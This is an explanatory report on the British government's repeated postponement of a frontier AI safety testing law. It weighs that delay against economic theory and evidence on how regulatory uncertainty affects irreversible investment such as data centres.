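# Postponing Frontier AI Safety Rules to Match Allies: Effects on Investment Uncertainty and Safety Oversight

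## The postponed British law and the case for delay

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build them are mostly American. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its range, because one model serves many purposes while an ordinary program does a specific job. Frontier safety rules are legal duties on the companies that develop such models, for example to test them before release, report incidents and publish risk assessments.

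Britain's Labour government promised frontier AI safety rules in 2024. By December 2026 it had introduced no bill, and its business secretary had publicly opposed compulsory testing, the main duty in the original plan. Britain is a mid-sized state in AI, meaning it has a substantial AI sector but few or no frontier developers and cannot set world rules alone. It wants American companies to build data centres and open offices there, and some in government have feared that binding rules would deter them, especially if those rules went further than American ones.

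In the meantime Britain relies on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Developers give it access voluntarily.

### What the law would have required

The government has published no draft of the bill, so its contents have to be inferred from ministers' remarks and press reports. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, contrasts that with the far broader scope of the European Union's AI Act. In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, described a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their test results.

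The plan then became more demanding. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the bill would have required companies to give their models to AISI for testing. The government's own testers would have worked on the models directly, whereas under a code on results, companies run the tests and officials read the results they receive.

In November 2023, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed with several governments to submit frontier models for evaluation before deployment. Jackson (2025) described legal enforcement of those agreements as a key focus of the British bill. A company that was keeping its word might therefore have faced little extra testing, but it stood to lose the freedom to stop submitting models, or to choose which ones to submit and when.

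The postponed bill was narrow by later standards. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out ten gaps in British law. The bill as reported would have dealt with one of them, the lack of statutory powers to access models, and perhaps part of another, on safety evidence before release. The committee also wanted mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous activity and protection for whistleblowers, none of which appears in the accounts of the 2024 plan.

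### From promise to refusal

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative programme, committed ministers to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models (Prime Minister's Office, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024). This commitment is weaker than it may sound, because most of the pledges around it have the name of a bill beside them in square brackets and this one does not. Kyle nevertheless said in November 2024 that he would legislate within the next year.

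Ministers had meant to introduce the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 three Labour sources put the date at summer 2025 or later, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, while ministers reconsidered their approach in response to American deregulation. Donald Trump had just returned to the White House and revoked a Biden executive order on AI. At a summit in Paris that month his vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The law firm Lewis Silkin thought it was now unclear whether a bill would come at all.

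By June 2025 Kyle was instead seeking a comprehensive bill that would cover copyright as well as safety, and Tech Monitor reported a wait of at least a year. Lewis Silkin (2025) did not expect the next parliamentary session, and with it the bill, before May 2026. The wider scope tied frontier safety to a much angrier dispute over ministers' proposal to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work, which newspapers and the creative industries were campaigning against. By late May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's legal bulletin *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the government no longer had a "preferred option" on copyright.

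*The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the 37 bills announced on 13 May 2026, and none is an AI bill. The closest is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which lets companies test new products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules (a regulatory "sandbox"). Three weeks later, in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026), the Labour peer Baroness Alexander asked when the government would launch its consultation on AI regulation, which the technology department had promised "in due course" in March 2025. The minister gave no date. The plans lapsed during the last months of Keir Starmer's premiership, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called them a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation.

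Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the technology department within days. Ball (2026) explains in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that AISI moved to a new unit at the centre of government, while frontier and emerging technologies went to the business department under Jonathan Reynolds. One technology consultant Ball interviewed expected Reynolds to spend his time looking for inward investment. The minister who would have to argue for a testing duty therefore also had the most reason to worry about its effect on investors.

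For some months the government sounded more open to legislation. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that in September a spokesperson warned against assuming that existing rules would always be enough. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. He proposed an international remedy. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, and a request that companies work with AISI on independent evaluation, but it contains no plan for a British law on frontier developers.

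Reynolds closed the matter, at least for now, on 6 December 2026, when he told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), he said that no single country could pass such a law by itself and that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it tried (the section "Access to foreign AI models" examines that fear). In the same interview, he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

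### The reasons ministers gave, and the ones reporters heard

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, gave the fullest public defence of the government's position in the Lords debate of 4 June 2026. She argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". Under this approach, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medicine and the Legal Services Board with AI in law, because each knows its own field, including its risks and competition. The government had written to 19 regulators in January asking how they would enable safe AI innovation. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, said he still had not heard why the government dropped its original commitment, Lloyd repeated her argument.

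Lloyd's argument is a decent one against a single AI regulator, which is roughly what Lord Holmes, who called the debate, had been asking about. It does much less to explain the missing frontier bill, because that bill concerned only a handful of developers and Lloyd's word "most" allows for exceptions. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, made the substantive objection that the serious risks of recent models originate at the point of development. If a model can break into computer networks, it has that ability before any hospital or law firm uses it, and no sector regulator is responsible for checking.

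Unnamed people in the Labour Party had given reporters quite different reasons in February 2025. They said ministers feared a backlash from the new American administration and worried that the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. One said there were still "no hard proposals" for the legislation, while another said a bill had been ready before Christmas but ministers were reluctant to introduce it. Computing, Jackson and Lewis Silkin all rely on The Guardian, so there is less independent reporting than the number of articles suggests.

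Still, the anonymous version fits the events better. The timing matches the change of government in Washington, as does Britain's conduct at the Paris summit. The technology department came close to confirming the investment motive when it told The Guardian that it was refining its proposals to "incentivise innovation and investment". Lloyd told the Lords that regulation and growth are not a trade-off, but if ministers believed that in 2025, they had no obvious reason to delay the law.

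The public reasons have since changed again. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his argument that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer whom Breese cites thought Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. But if Narayan is right, nobody was going to train a frontier model in Britain anyway, so a safety law cannot drive that work away. Any investment at risk would have to be in something else, such as data centres that run finished models, or research offices.

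### Four terms, with a data centre as the example

Suppose a company plans a £1 billion data centre in Britain and expects to rent it to a frontier developer. (The figures are invented.) About £600 million would go on chips and servers, which the company could sell or ship abroad if the project failed. The other £400 million would go on site works, the building and the grid connection. This second part is irreversible investment, meaning spending that the investor cannot recover if conditions turn bad.

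Investors face policy uncertainty when they cannot predict which rules will apply, when, or for how long. In early 2025, the company in the example could not have known whether its tenant would have to submit models to AISI, whether the duty would start that summer or years later, or whether a later government would repeal it.

If Parliament instead passes the law, everyone expects it to last, and it costs the tenant £5 million a year, the tenant will deduct that amount from the rent it is willing to pay. The data centre is then worth less to its owner by a known amount. This is the level effect, the effect on investment of a rule's cost, as distinct from its uncertainty. A rule that is equally likely to cost nothing or £10 million a year has the same average cost, but it may change the company's behaviour in another way, because the company cannot recover the £400 million once it has spent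 it. "Why uncertain rules make investors wait" explains the mechanism.

Divergence cost is the extra cost to firms of meeting rules that differ between countries. If American law already required a £5 million test and Britain required a slightly different one costing another £2 million, the divergence cost would be £2 million. If Britain accepted the American results, the divergence cost would be close to zero, even though Britain had a rule. If the United States had no rule, the whole cost of the British test would be a divergence cost. This is probably why the British debate so often treats the cost of rules and the cost of divergence as the same thing.

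The promised duties would have fallen on companies that develop models, not on data centres, which complicates the whole example. If the duties applied to models sold in Britain, as Byrne's reply implies, a developer could not avoid them by renting data centre space in Norway. A testing law would then affect the data centre only indirectly, through the tenant's budget or investors' general impression of the country.

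### Three claims for delay

People who defend the postponement tend to make three claims at once, and different evidence bears on each.

One argument for delay is that rules deter investment because they cost money, which is a claim about the level effect. Lord Young, a Conservative, told the Lords that red tape would favour rich incumbents and penalise "scrappy upstarts", though a law confined to a handful of frontier developers would hardly affect upstarts. Jackson cites a Microsoft report according to which a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain over £150 billion, but that is an estimate of the value of using AI and has no bearing on whether a testing duty would slow anyone down. On the other side, Lord Black, also a Conservative, pointed to Google, which had just offered publishers more control over their work after Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements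 on its search business. He took this as proof that big technology companies do not flee from proportionate rules, but it is only one case, about search. The section "Whether safety rules themselves reduce AI investment" has better evidence. Taken alone, the claim that rules cost too much supports having no law rather than postponing one, since a rule that is too expensive in 2025 may well be too expensive in 2028.

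Another argument for delay is that differing from the United States deters investment, particularly by American firms. The size of this problem depends on what Washington does. In the week of the Lords debate, Trump issued an order on government review of new frontier models before release, which Baroness Alexander understood as compulsory and Lord Taylor as voluntary. If American rules do become compulsory, keeping in step with the United States would be a reason for Britain to legislate. "Waiting for United States policy to settle" discusses this further.

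The last claim is that waiting will reduce uncertainty. Once American policy has settled, or the G20 has agreed on principles, Britain could write its law once and investors would know the rules. Peers called this policy "wait and see", and Burnham's preference for an international compact rests on similar reasoning. Whether waiting helps investors depends on how they react to doubt about future rules (see "Why uncertain rules make investors wait" and "What studies of policy uncertainty have measured") and on whether delay reduces that doubt. The British bill was due by Christmas 2024, then in summer 2025, then in the session that opened in May 2026, and has had no date since (see "Whether postponement shortens or prolongs uncertainty").

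## Why uncertain rules make investors wait

Suppose a company can build a project in Britain for £100 million and cannot recover any of the money once it has spent it. If Parliament settles on light rules, the project will be worth £140 million. Strict rules would make it worth £90 million. The company thinks the two are equally likely and expects to learn the answer in a year. It discounts the future at 10% a year, so £110 million next year is worth £100 million to it now. (The figures are again invented.)

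If the company builds today, it pays £100 million for something worth £115 million on average, an average gain of £15 million. Business schools teach managers to go ahead whenever a project is worth more than it costs, so by that test it should build. But it can also wait a year. If the rules turn out light, it builds then and gains £40 million. If they turn out strict, it keeps its money. An even chance of £40 million is worth £20 million next year, or £18.2 million today, so waiting beats building now by £3.2 million. That difference is the option value of waiting, meaning what an investor gains by delaying a decision until more is known.

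Pindyck (1990) works through a similar factory example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* and counts the lost right to wait as a cost. A company that builds today gives up that right, which was worth £18.2 million. This brings the full cost of building to £118.2 million, more than the £115 million the project is worth. The calculation uses only averages, so the result would be the same for an owner who did not mind risk.

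Suppose Parliament passes a moderate law that everyone expects to last, and the project is certain to be worth £115 million. Building today brings a gain of £15 million, while the same gain a year later would be worth only £13.6 million today, so the company builds now. If Parliament instead passes the strict rules and they are certain to last, the company never builds. Removing the uncertainty therefore helps only if the project is still worth building under the new rule. But the company would build this year even if a settled rule made the project worth only £105 million, well below its average value under uncertainty.

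The company might still dislike the middling law, because it would cut the value of the opportunity from £18.2 million, its value while the rules are uncertain, to £15 million. The company could rationally lobby against the law and, if it lost, build at once. Pindyck describes something similar among oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell but became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and spent less on developing them. A company's opposition to a bill is therefore weak evidence about whether it would invest once the bill became law.

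### Why only the bad news matters

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, worked out a general rule for such decisions. He considered an investor who learns a little more in each period but bears a cost for each period of delay, such as lost output or more expensive construction. The investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that the next piece of news will make the commitment a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

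In the £100 million example, delay costs £1.36 million, the difference between gaining £15 million now and gaining it a year late. Investing now carries a one-half chance of losing £10 million, because strict rules would leave the company with a £90 million project that cost £100 million. Waiting avoids that expected loss of £5 million a year from now, which is worth £4.55 million today. Subtracting the cost of delay leaves the same £3.2 million as before.

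If the rules turn out to be light, the company has no reason to regret having built early, so that outcome affects neither the chance nor the size of the mistake of building too early. Waiting therefore protects the company only against the bad news of stricter rules. The economist Maoz calls this the "Bad News Principle" and credits Bernanke with it.

The company would build today if the project's value under strict rules rose from £90 million to a little over £96 million. If that value stayed at £90 million, the value under light rules would have to rise from £140 million to £210 million to have the same effect, and this would work only because the company loses more by postponing a more valuable project. (In Bernanke's own model, the cost of delay is fixed separately, so raising the value under light rules has no effect.) A government that wants building to start this year would do better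 to limit how strict the rules could become than to make the light rules more favourable. The company would also build without waiting if it thought the chance of strict rules was below about 27%.

Bernanke's main example is an economy that imports its energy from exporters who have just formed a cartel that may or may not last. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which earn more if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which earn more if it survives. Both kinds earn something in either case, while idle money earns nothing. Investors may still build neither for a while, because nobody wants to be stuck with the wrong kind. Once the cartel looks permanent, they put their accumulated money into energy-saving machines all at once.

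Higher potential returns do not necessarily end the wait. Bernanke multiplies the lowest of the three possible returns by ten, the middle one by a hundred and the highest by a thousand, and concludes that investment would probably fall to zero, because the reward for choosing correctly grows by more than the cost of waiting. AI's potential value may therefore not be enough to overcome investors' doubts about regulation.

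He also notes that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the timing of investment, which matters a good deal for a country that keeps putting off a decision. Investors benefit from waiting because they expect to learn something. If the company in the example expected no answer for many years, a year's delay would cost it the same £1.36 million and it would learn nothing ("Whether postponement shortens or prolongs uncertainty" reworks the example with later dates).

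### Waiting for a decision with a date

Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, models a government that announces it will change a tax on a certain date without saying what the new rate will be. Each firm receives a steady flow of projects, such as sites for new plants, that no other firm can take. Stokey proves that unless the firm already knows the new rate, it will always stop investing for some period before the date and let cash and projects build up. The pause is short if the possible rates are close together, and it does not start immediately if the date is far off.

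In her numerical example, the tax rate is 20%, and the government gives six months' notice that it will become either 22% or 42%, with roughly even odds. A firm that is still growing stops investing for the full six months, starting on the day of the announcement, while its existing equipment wears out. When it learns the new rate, it carries out the projects it has postponed in a burst. This happens at either rate, even though both are higher than the old one. The burst is larger at 22%, where the firm runs out of cash before it runs out of projects.

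A fall in investment before a law therefore does not reliably show how much the law will eventually cost a country, because some of the spending has only been postponed. This delay also makes the effect hard to measure, since a study that ends too early includes the fall but not the recovery (see "What studies of policy uncertainty have measured").

Stokey also models a policy change whose date is random. If the change is likely to come soon, firms hold projects back as before. If it is unlikely to come soon, they invest almost as usual, which agrees with Bernanke's remark. An investor who believed in autumn 2024 that a British bill would appear by Christmas had a reason to wait a few months, while one who expects no bill has very little reason to wait. Stokey nevertheless warns that governments which stall on a major policy issue may impose "substantial hidden costs", because a pause by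 many firms at once can depress the whole economy.

### Doubting that a policy will last

Investors may also know the current rule but doubt that it will last. Dani Rodrik, a development economist, studied this problem because private investors had barely responded to the economic reforms that many indebted countries made in the 1980s. *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik 1989, published in final form in 1991) considers an investor who can move money into an activity that a reform has made more profitable. Moving the money in costs something, as does moving it out again, and every year there is some chance that the government will reverse the reform.

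When a reversal would be bad enough to drive the investor out, the risk of it works like a yearly tax equal to the yearly chance of reversal multiplied by the combined cost of getting in and out. If these costs come to three-quarters of the price of the equipment, as Rodrik assumes, the government would have to pay a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points a year to offset a 10% chance of reversal, and 15 points to offset a 20% chance. On the same assumptions, a reform that raises returns by ten points makes investment less attractive than before if investors put the yearly chance of reversal above about 13%.

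In Britain, the favourable policy that investors may doubt is the absence of a testing duty. Rodrik's large numbers do not carry over, because a testing duty would hardly make anyone abandon a finished data centre. His formula for mild reversals is closer. There the investor stays and bears the cost, and demands compensation in advance equal to this share of it:

π / (ρ + π)

Here π is the yearly chance that the rule arrives, and ρ is the investor's discount rate. If both are 10%, the share is one half, so the investor already behaves as though half the cost of a permanent law were in force. If the discount rate is instead 2.5%, the value Rodrik uses, the share is 80%.

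Rodrik's formula gives the average yearly cost of a rule that starts at an unknown date. The level of that cost discourages the investor, rather than the uncertainty, so a smaller rule that was certain from the outset would discourage them just as much. The investor in this model also has no reason to wait, because next year's odds will be the same as this year's. If the terms are too poor today, they will be too poor next year, so the investor puts the money elsewhere. Rodrik therefore explains why investors might permanently value a country less if its policy never looks settled, while Bernanke and Stokey explain why investors pause before a decision.

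He adds that investors' pessimism can be self-fulfilling. Firms that have invested will lobby to keep the reform, so a reform that attracts few investors has few defenders and is easier to reverse. It is unclear how far this applies to frontier AI, because the largest American companies can lobby in London whether or not they have built much in Britain.

### How far above its cost a project must be

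The £100 million example has one source of doubt, which ends after a year. The value of most real projects keeps changing with demand, prices and technology. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied when a company should commit in those conditions and found that, with fairly ordinary numbers, it may be best to wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck later developed this work in *Investment under Uncertainty*, the standard book on the subject.

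The model supposes that the project's value, V, moves up and down at random and that the company may pay a fixed cost, I, at any time to get the project. Let F(V) be what the right to do so is worth. Two conditions then determine the trigger value V*, at which the company should stop waiting. At V* the right must be worth exactly what the company gets by using it, so F(V*) = V* − I. And F must have a slope of 1 there, the same slope as V − I, because otherwise the company could do better by acting slightly earlier or later. The function that fits has the form F(V) = aV^β, where a and β are constants. If one puts this into both conditions, a drops out and leaves V* − I = V*/β, which rearranges to:

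V* = I · β / (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

The symbols mean the following.

- V* is the value the project must reach before the company should invest.
- I is the cost of the project, which the company cannot recover.
- r is the yearly interest rate on a safe asset.
- δ (delta) is what the company gives up each year by not owning the project, as a share of the project's value. For a data centre it would be mainly the rent, after costs. A higher δ can also stand for rivals moving into the market.
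- σ (sigma) is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value.
- β (beta) is the percentage by which the right to invest gains value when the project gains 1%. It is always above 1, and it falls towards 1 as volatility rises, which pushes V* up.

The formula for β above assumes that all riskless investments earn the same rate, r. An investor can combine the right to invest with a bet against the project so that their random movements cancel. The combination is then riskless, so it must earn exactly r. This requirement reduces to the quadratic equation ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0, and β is its positive solution.

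When r and δ are both 4%, the terms in r − δ vanish and β is ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²). At 20% volatility, σ² is 0.04, the square root is that of 2.25, and β is 2. The trigger is then 2I. At 40% volatility, σ² is 0.16, the square root is that of 0.75, β is about 1.37, and the trigger is about 3.7I. Pindyck considers volatilities of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. With r at 4%, a £100 million project has these triggers:

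| Volatility (σ) | Trigger if δ is 4% | Trigger if δ is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £142m | £111m |
| 20% | £200m | £139m |
| 30% | £276m | £178m |
| 40% | £373m | £228m |

The second column is hard to reconcile with how AI companies are investing. Demand for computing power is very uncertain, yet they have been building data centres rapidly. Either they are ignoring the value of waiting or, more plausibly, they think waiting costs them far more than 4% a year.

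The formula describes doubt that never ends, so it does not suit a single pending bill, which is a one-off event. It is more useful for showing how doubts combine. Suppose market conditions alone give a data centre 40% volatility, and unsettled regulation adds an independent 5%. Independent volatilities combine through their squares, so the total is only 40.3%, and the trigger rises from £373 million to £377 million. If regulation were the only source of doubt, the same 5% would put the trigger at £119 million, almost a fifth above cost. Perpetual regulatory doubt should therefore most affect investments that are otherwise predictable, which frontier AI investments are not.

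### When doubt does not delay investment

The most obvious reason not to wait is that a rival may take the project. Stokey's result assumes that only one firm can take each project. She notes that if several firms could start the same project, they would race to be first and none would delay. In the £100 million example, a 17.5% chance of losing the project to a rival during the year is enough to remove the whole advantage of waiting. This exception fits start-ups best, since another small company can usually copy what they do. It also fits model developers well, because they compete for the same customers and a small pool of researchers. Data centres are a mixed case. The owner of a site with a grid connection has a nearly exclusive project and can delay it, but the tenant it hopes for may sign with another site in the meantime.

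Long construction times can also weaken the case for waiting. Suppose the £100 million project needs a year of preparation before the main building work, with the rest of the cost due when the preparation ends. If the preparation costs £3 million, starting now is worth £16.5 million and waiting a year is worth £16.4 million. The company risks only £3 million if the rules turn out strict, and it is a year ahead if they turn out light. If the preparation costs £20 million, starting now is worth £11.8 million and waiting is worth £15.7 million, so the company waits. For data centres, this suggests that companies will carry on with the cheap early steps, such as planning applications and requests for a grid connection, while delaying the expensive ones. A government that counts applications and announcements could easily miss the pause.

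A delay can also last longer than the investor planned. If the company in the one-year example lost its place in the queue for a grid connection and had to build after three years instead of one, waiting would be worth £15.0 million, the same as building today.

A firm has less to regret about an investment if it can sell or move the assets. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* explains that the option to pull out later makes a firm more willing to invest now, while the option to expand later makes it less willing, because it can add capacity when needed. Bernanke doubts that second-hand markets help much, since bad news that reaches everyone also lowers the second-hand price. His objection applies to an energy cartel but much less to a British law, which would not make computer chips any less useful in Norway. But Pindyck points out that even new computers resell for well below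 their purchase price, because buyers suspect defects.

In the earlier data centre example, the company could recover at most £600 million of its £1 billion investment, the amount it spent on chips and servers. The right to sell them is valuable only if the rules could leave the project worth less than the resale price. If strict rules left the project worth 90% of its cost, the company would do better to carry on than to sell for 60% or less. The order of spending is also a disadvantage, because the irreversible part comes before the chips.

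Opening an office is easier to reverse than building a data centre. A developer can give up the lease and offer its staff jobs elsewhere, although Pindyck counts the costs of hiring, training and firing as partly sunk. It can also start with twenty people and add more later. Uncertainty about the rules would therefore affect how fast a London office grows more than whether it opens. Even that effect is weak if a developer's duties under the rules depend on its sales in Britain and not on having an office there.

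The last exception is investments whose gains rise faster than their losses. A start-up that rents its computing power by the hour can take on many customers when conditions are good and cut its bills when they are bad, so its average result under uncertain rules may be better than its result under an average rule. Waiting can still be worth more. Suppose the light rules in the £100 million example made the project worth £180 million instead of £140 million. Building now would be worth £35 million and waiting £36.4 million, because the larger gain would still be there a year later. Uneven gains bring investment forward only if the investor sinks little money or the gains go to those who start early, and start-ups often meet both conditions. Bernanke allowed for the second, noting that investors who learn by doing may have a reason to go ahead under uncertainty.

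Data centre investors, then, have the most reason to wait, but a testing duty may cost them too little to make them regret building. Suppose the tenant's testing at the £1 billion data centre will cost either nothing or £10 million a year, with even odds, and the tenant takes the whole amount off its rent for ever. At a 10% discount rate, the £10 million bill would lower the building's value by £100 million. A data centre worth £1.15 billion without the duty would still be worth £1.05 billion with it, which is more than it cost, so the company building it has no reason to wait a year to learn the outcome. The company waits only if the value without the duty is below about £1.09 billion, or roughly 9% above cost. Even this exaggerates the effect, since it charges a developer's entire testing bill to one building. Doubt about frontier safety rules would hold back much construction in Britain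 only if investors feared something much worse than the testing duty that ministers described, such as a tenant leaving the British market altogether.

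## What studies of policy uncertainty have measured

This theory is hard to test because uncertainty usually comes with bad news. When a government fights over its budget during a recession, companies may invest less because they cannot predict the budget or because they are selling less. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison group of companies that the uncertainty hardly affects.

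### Counting newspaper articles

In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) searched ten leading American newspapers for articles that contained a word for the economy, a word for uncertainty and a policy word such as "regulation" or "Congress". They divided each newspaper's monthly count by the number of articles it published, put the newspapers on a common scale and set the average for 1985 to 2009 at 100. The index rises sharply around close presidential elections, the attacks of September 2001 and the 2011 dispute over the federal debt limit.

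A count like this could easily just measure how excited journalists are, so Baker and colleagues had students read 12,000 articles and judge each one. The index based on the students' judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the automated one in quarterly data (1 would be a perfect match). The automated index also showed no large jump during the federal government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996. Newspapers published more than 8,000 articles about the shutdowns, but fewer than 2% mentioned uncertainty.

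To connect the index to investment, they ranked companies by how much of their revenue comes from the federal government. Guided missile makers get 78% of their revenue this way, while most industries get very little. If policy uncertainty reduces investment, it should do so more for the missile makers. Comparing companies within the same quarter removes the effect of anything that affects them all equally, such as a recession. Between 2006 and 2012 the index rose by 135%. For a company that sells a quarter of its output to the government, the estimates imply that this rise cut the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%. The result holds when they control for changes in government spending, so it does not merely reflect companies expecting smaller orders.

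Their result on regulation is closer to the case of AI safety rules. They built separate indexes for policy areas by requiring extra words, such as "hospital" for health care. When uncertainty about financial regulation rose, finance companies invested less, although the government buys almost nothing from them. Health care companies also invested less when uncertainty about health policy rose. Most of the effects were modest. The rise in uncertainty from 2006 to 2012 implies a 2.9% drop in investment for health care and smaller drops for the other industries they examined.

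Baker and colleagues also estimated that, across the whole American economy, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded a fall in investment that reached about 6%. This is weaker evidence, because it has no comparison group and governments often change policy in response to a bad economy. When the economists added a measure of consumer confidence to their model, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by about a third, so the index partly reflects general pessimism. They do not claim to have proved that uncertainty caused the fall in investment.

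Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used a version of the same index to see which companies react most. They found a strong negative relation between uncertainty and investment, and a significantly stronger one among companies whose investments are harder to reverse. Bernanke and Pindyck would predict this difference. General pessimism about the economy would not obviously produce it, though it might do so indirectly if companies with a lot of fixed plant also suffer most in recessions.

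### Elections

Elections offer a cleaner test when their dates are fixed, because a recession cannot bring them forward. Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, studied companies around the world between 1980 and 2005. Countries vote in different years, so companies in countries without an election provide a rough comparison. After allowing for economic conditions and growth opportunities, Julio and Yook found that companies invested 4.8% less on average in election years.

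The same economists then studied American companies' investment in their foreign affiliates, the kind of investment the British government worries about. *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital* (Julio and Yook, 2013) found that this investment drops just before an election in the host country, and by more than domestic investment does. The drop is larger where governments reverse policies more often and where the election result is harder to predict. Multinationals may react more strongly than local firms because they can put the money in another country.

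*Political regimes, investment and electoral uncertainty* reports that fixed investment falls by up to 2.3% during presidential elections, and that intangible investment, which is spending on things like research and software, falls by 4.47% in parliamentary election years. A company cannot resell a research project that it abandons halfway, so an AI company's London office may be more exposed to policy uncertainty than its short lease suggests.

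An election puts almost everything in doubt, including taxes, public spending and regulation, whereas a duty on a handful of AI developers is a far smaller matter. Governments may also slow their own contracts and permits before a vote, which would reduce investment even if no company were uncertain about anything. Election studies are therefore better evidence that companies wait than of how long they would wait for a single bill.

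### Rules in doubt: wind farms and coal plants

Some economists have studied uncertainty about particular rules. From the 1990s, many American states passed laws requiring electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. Similar laws in similar states had very different results. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) suspected that investors trusted some states less than others, and she used a state's repeal of an earlier reform as a sign that investors might distrust it. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states opened their electricity industries to competition, and eight later repealed the change.

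*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, a presentation of Fabrizio (2011), reports that after a renewable energy law, yearly investment in new renewable capacity rose by 176 megawatts in states with no repeal on their record and by 63 megawatts in states with one. Once Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, demand and local politics, the law made almost no difference in the second group. She also found that a repeal in the host state discouraged projects meant to satisfy that state's own law, but not projects that served demand created by laws elsewhere in the region. Similarly, an unpredictable British law would pose less risk to a data centre in Britain if its tenant sells mostly to foreign customers.

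Eight repeals is a small sample, and states that undo reforms may differ from others in ways that also deter investors. However, Fabrizio found no difference in investment trends before the repeals, and her results held when she predicted repeal from features of state government, such as whether voters elect utility regulators. A more basic limitation is that these investors' wind farms were worth much less without the law. An investor who fears repeal therefore expects a lower return on average, as in Rodrik's model, so Fabrizio's figures combine the effect of uncertainty with the effect of worse expected terms.

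A court case provided a sharper comparison. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, under which coal plants in 28 eastern states would, from 2010, have to surrender two pollution permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, at the edge of the area, went to court to get out. Until the court ruled in December 2008, their plants had more reason than the others to doubt that the rule would apply to them. (Other lawsuits attacked the whole rule, but they threatened every plant in the area.)

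A coal plant can cut its sulphur emissions by installing a scrubber, an exhaust-cleaning system with a high upfront cost. It can also buy cleaner coal or more permits, and can stop buying either at any time. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, found that plants in the three states, Florida, Minnesota and Texas, installed fewer scrubbers during the wait and relied more on the flexible options. After the court released Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas in the scheme, plants in those two states were relatively more likely to install scrubbers. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), gives a 13% shortfall in pollution reduction and $124 million in extra compliance costs. The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size, since the cost estimate was $386 million in Dorsey's January 2017 draft and $252 million in the April 2017 draft.

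The raw figures from Dorsey's working paper show why the comparison needs care:

| Coal boilers | Florida, Minnesota and Texas | Other states under the rule | States outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 81 | 880 | 200 |
| Average age in 2004 (years) | 27 | 40 | 32 |
| Already had a scrubber in 2004 | 40% | 15% | 42% |
| Emission rate in 2004 (pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU of heat) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
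| Emission rate in 2009 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 0.53 |

Emissions fell by 11% in the three states and 23% in the others under the rule. But the three states' boilers were already newer and cleaner, so they had less to cut. Dorsey dealt with this by following each boiler over time and comparing plants that the same company ran in both groups of states. He also checked an earlier pollution programme that nobody had sued over, and found that plants in the three states had responded to it like plants elsewhere.

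These checks cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of lower odds, because the lawsuit made the rule less likely as well as less certain. An owner who sees a 60% chance of regulation has less reason to buy a scrubber than one who sees a 95% chance, even if uncertainty itself doesn't matter to either of them. The rush to install scrubbers after the ruling fits the theory that uncertainty makes firms wait, but it also fits owners responding to the changed odds.

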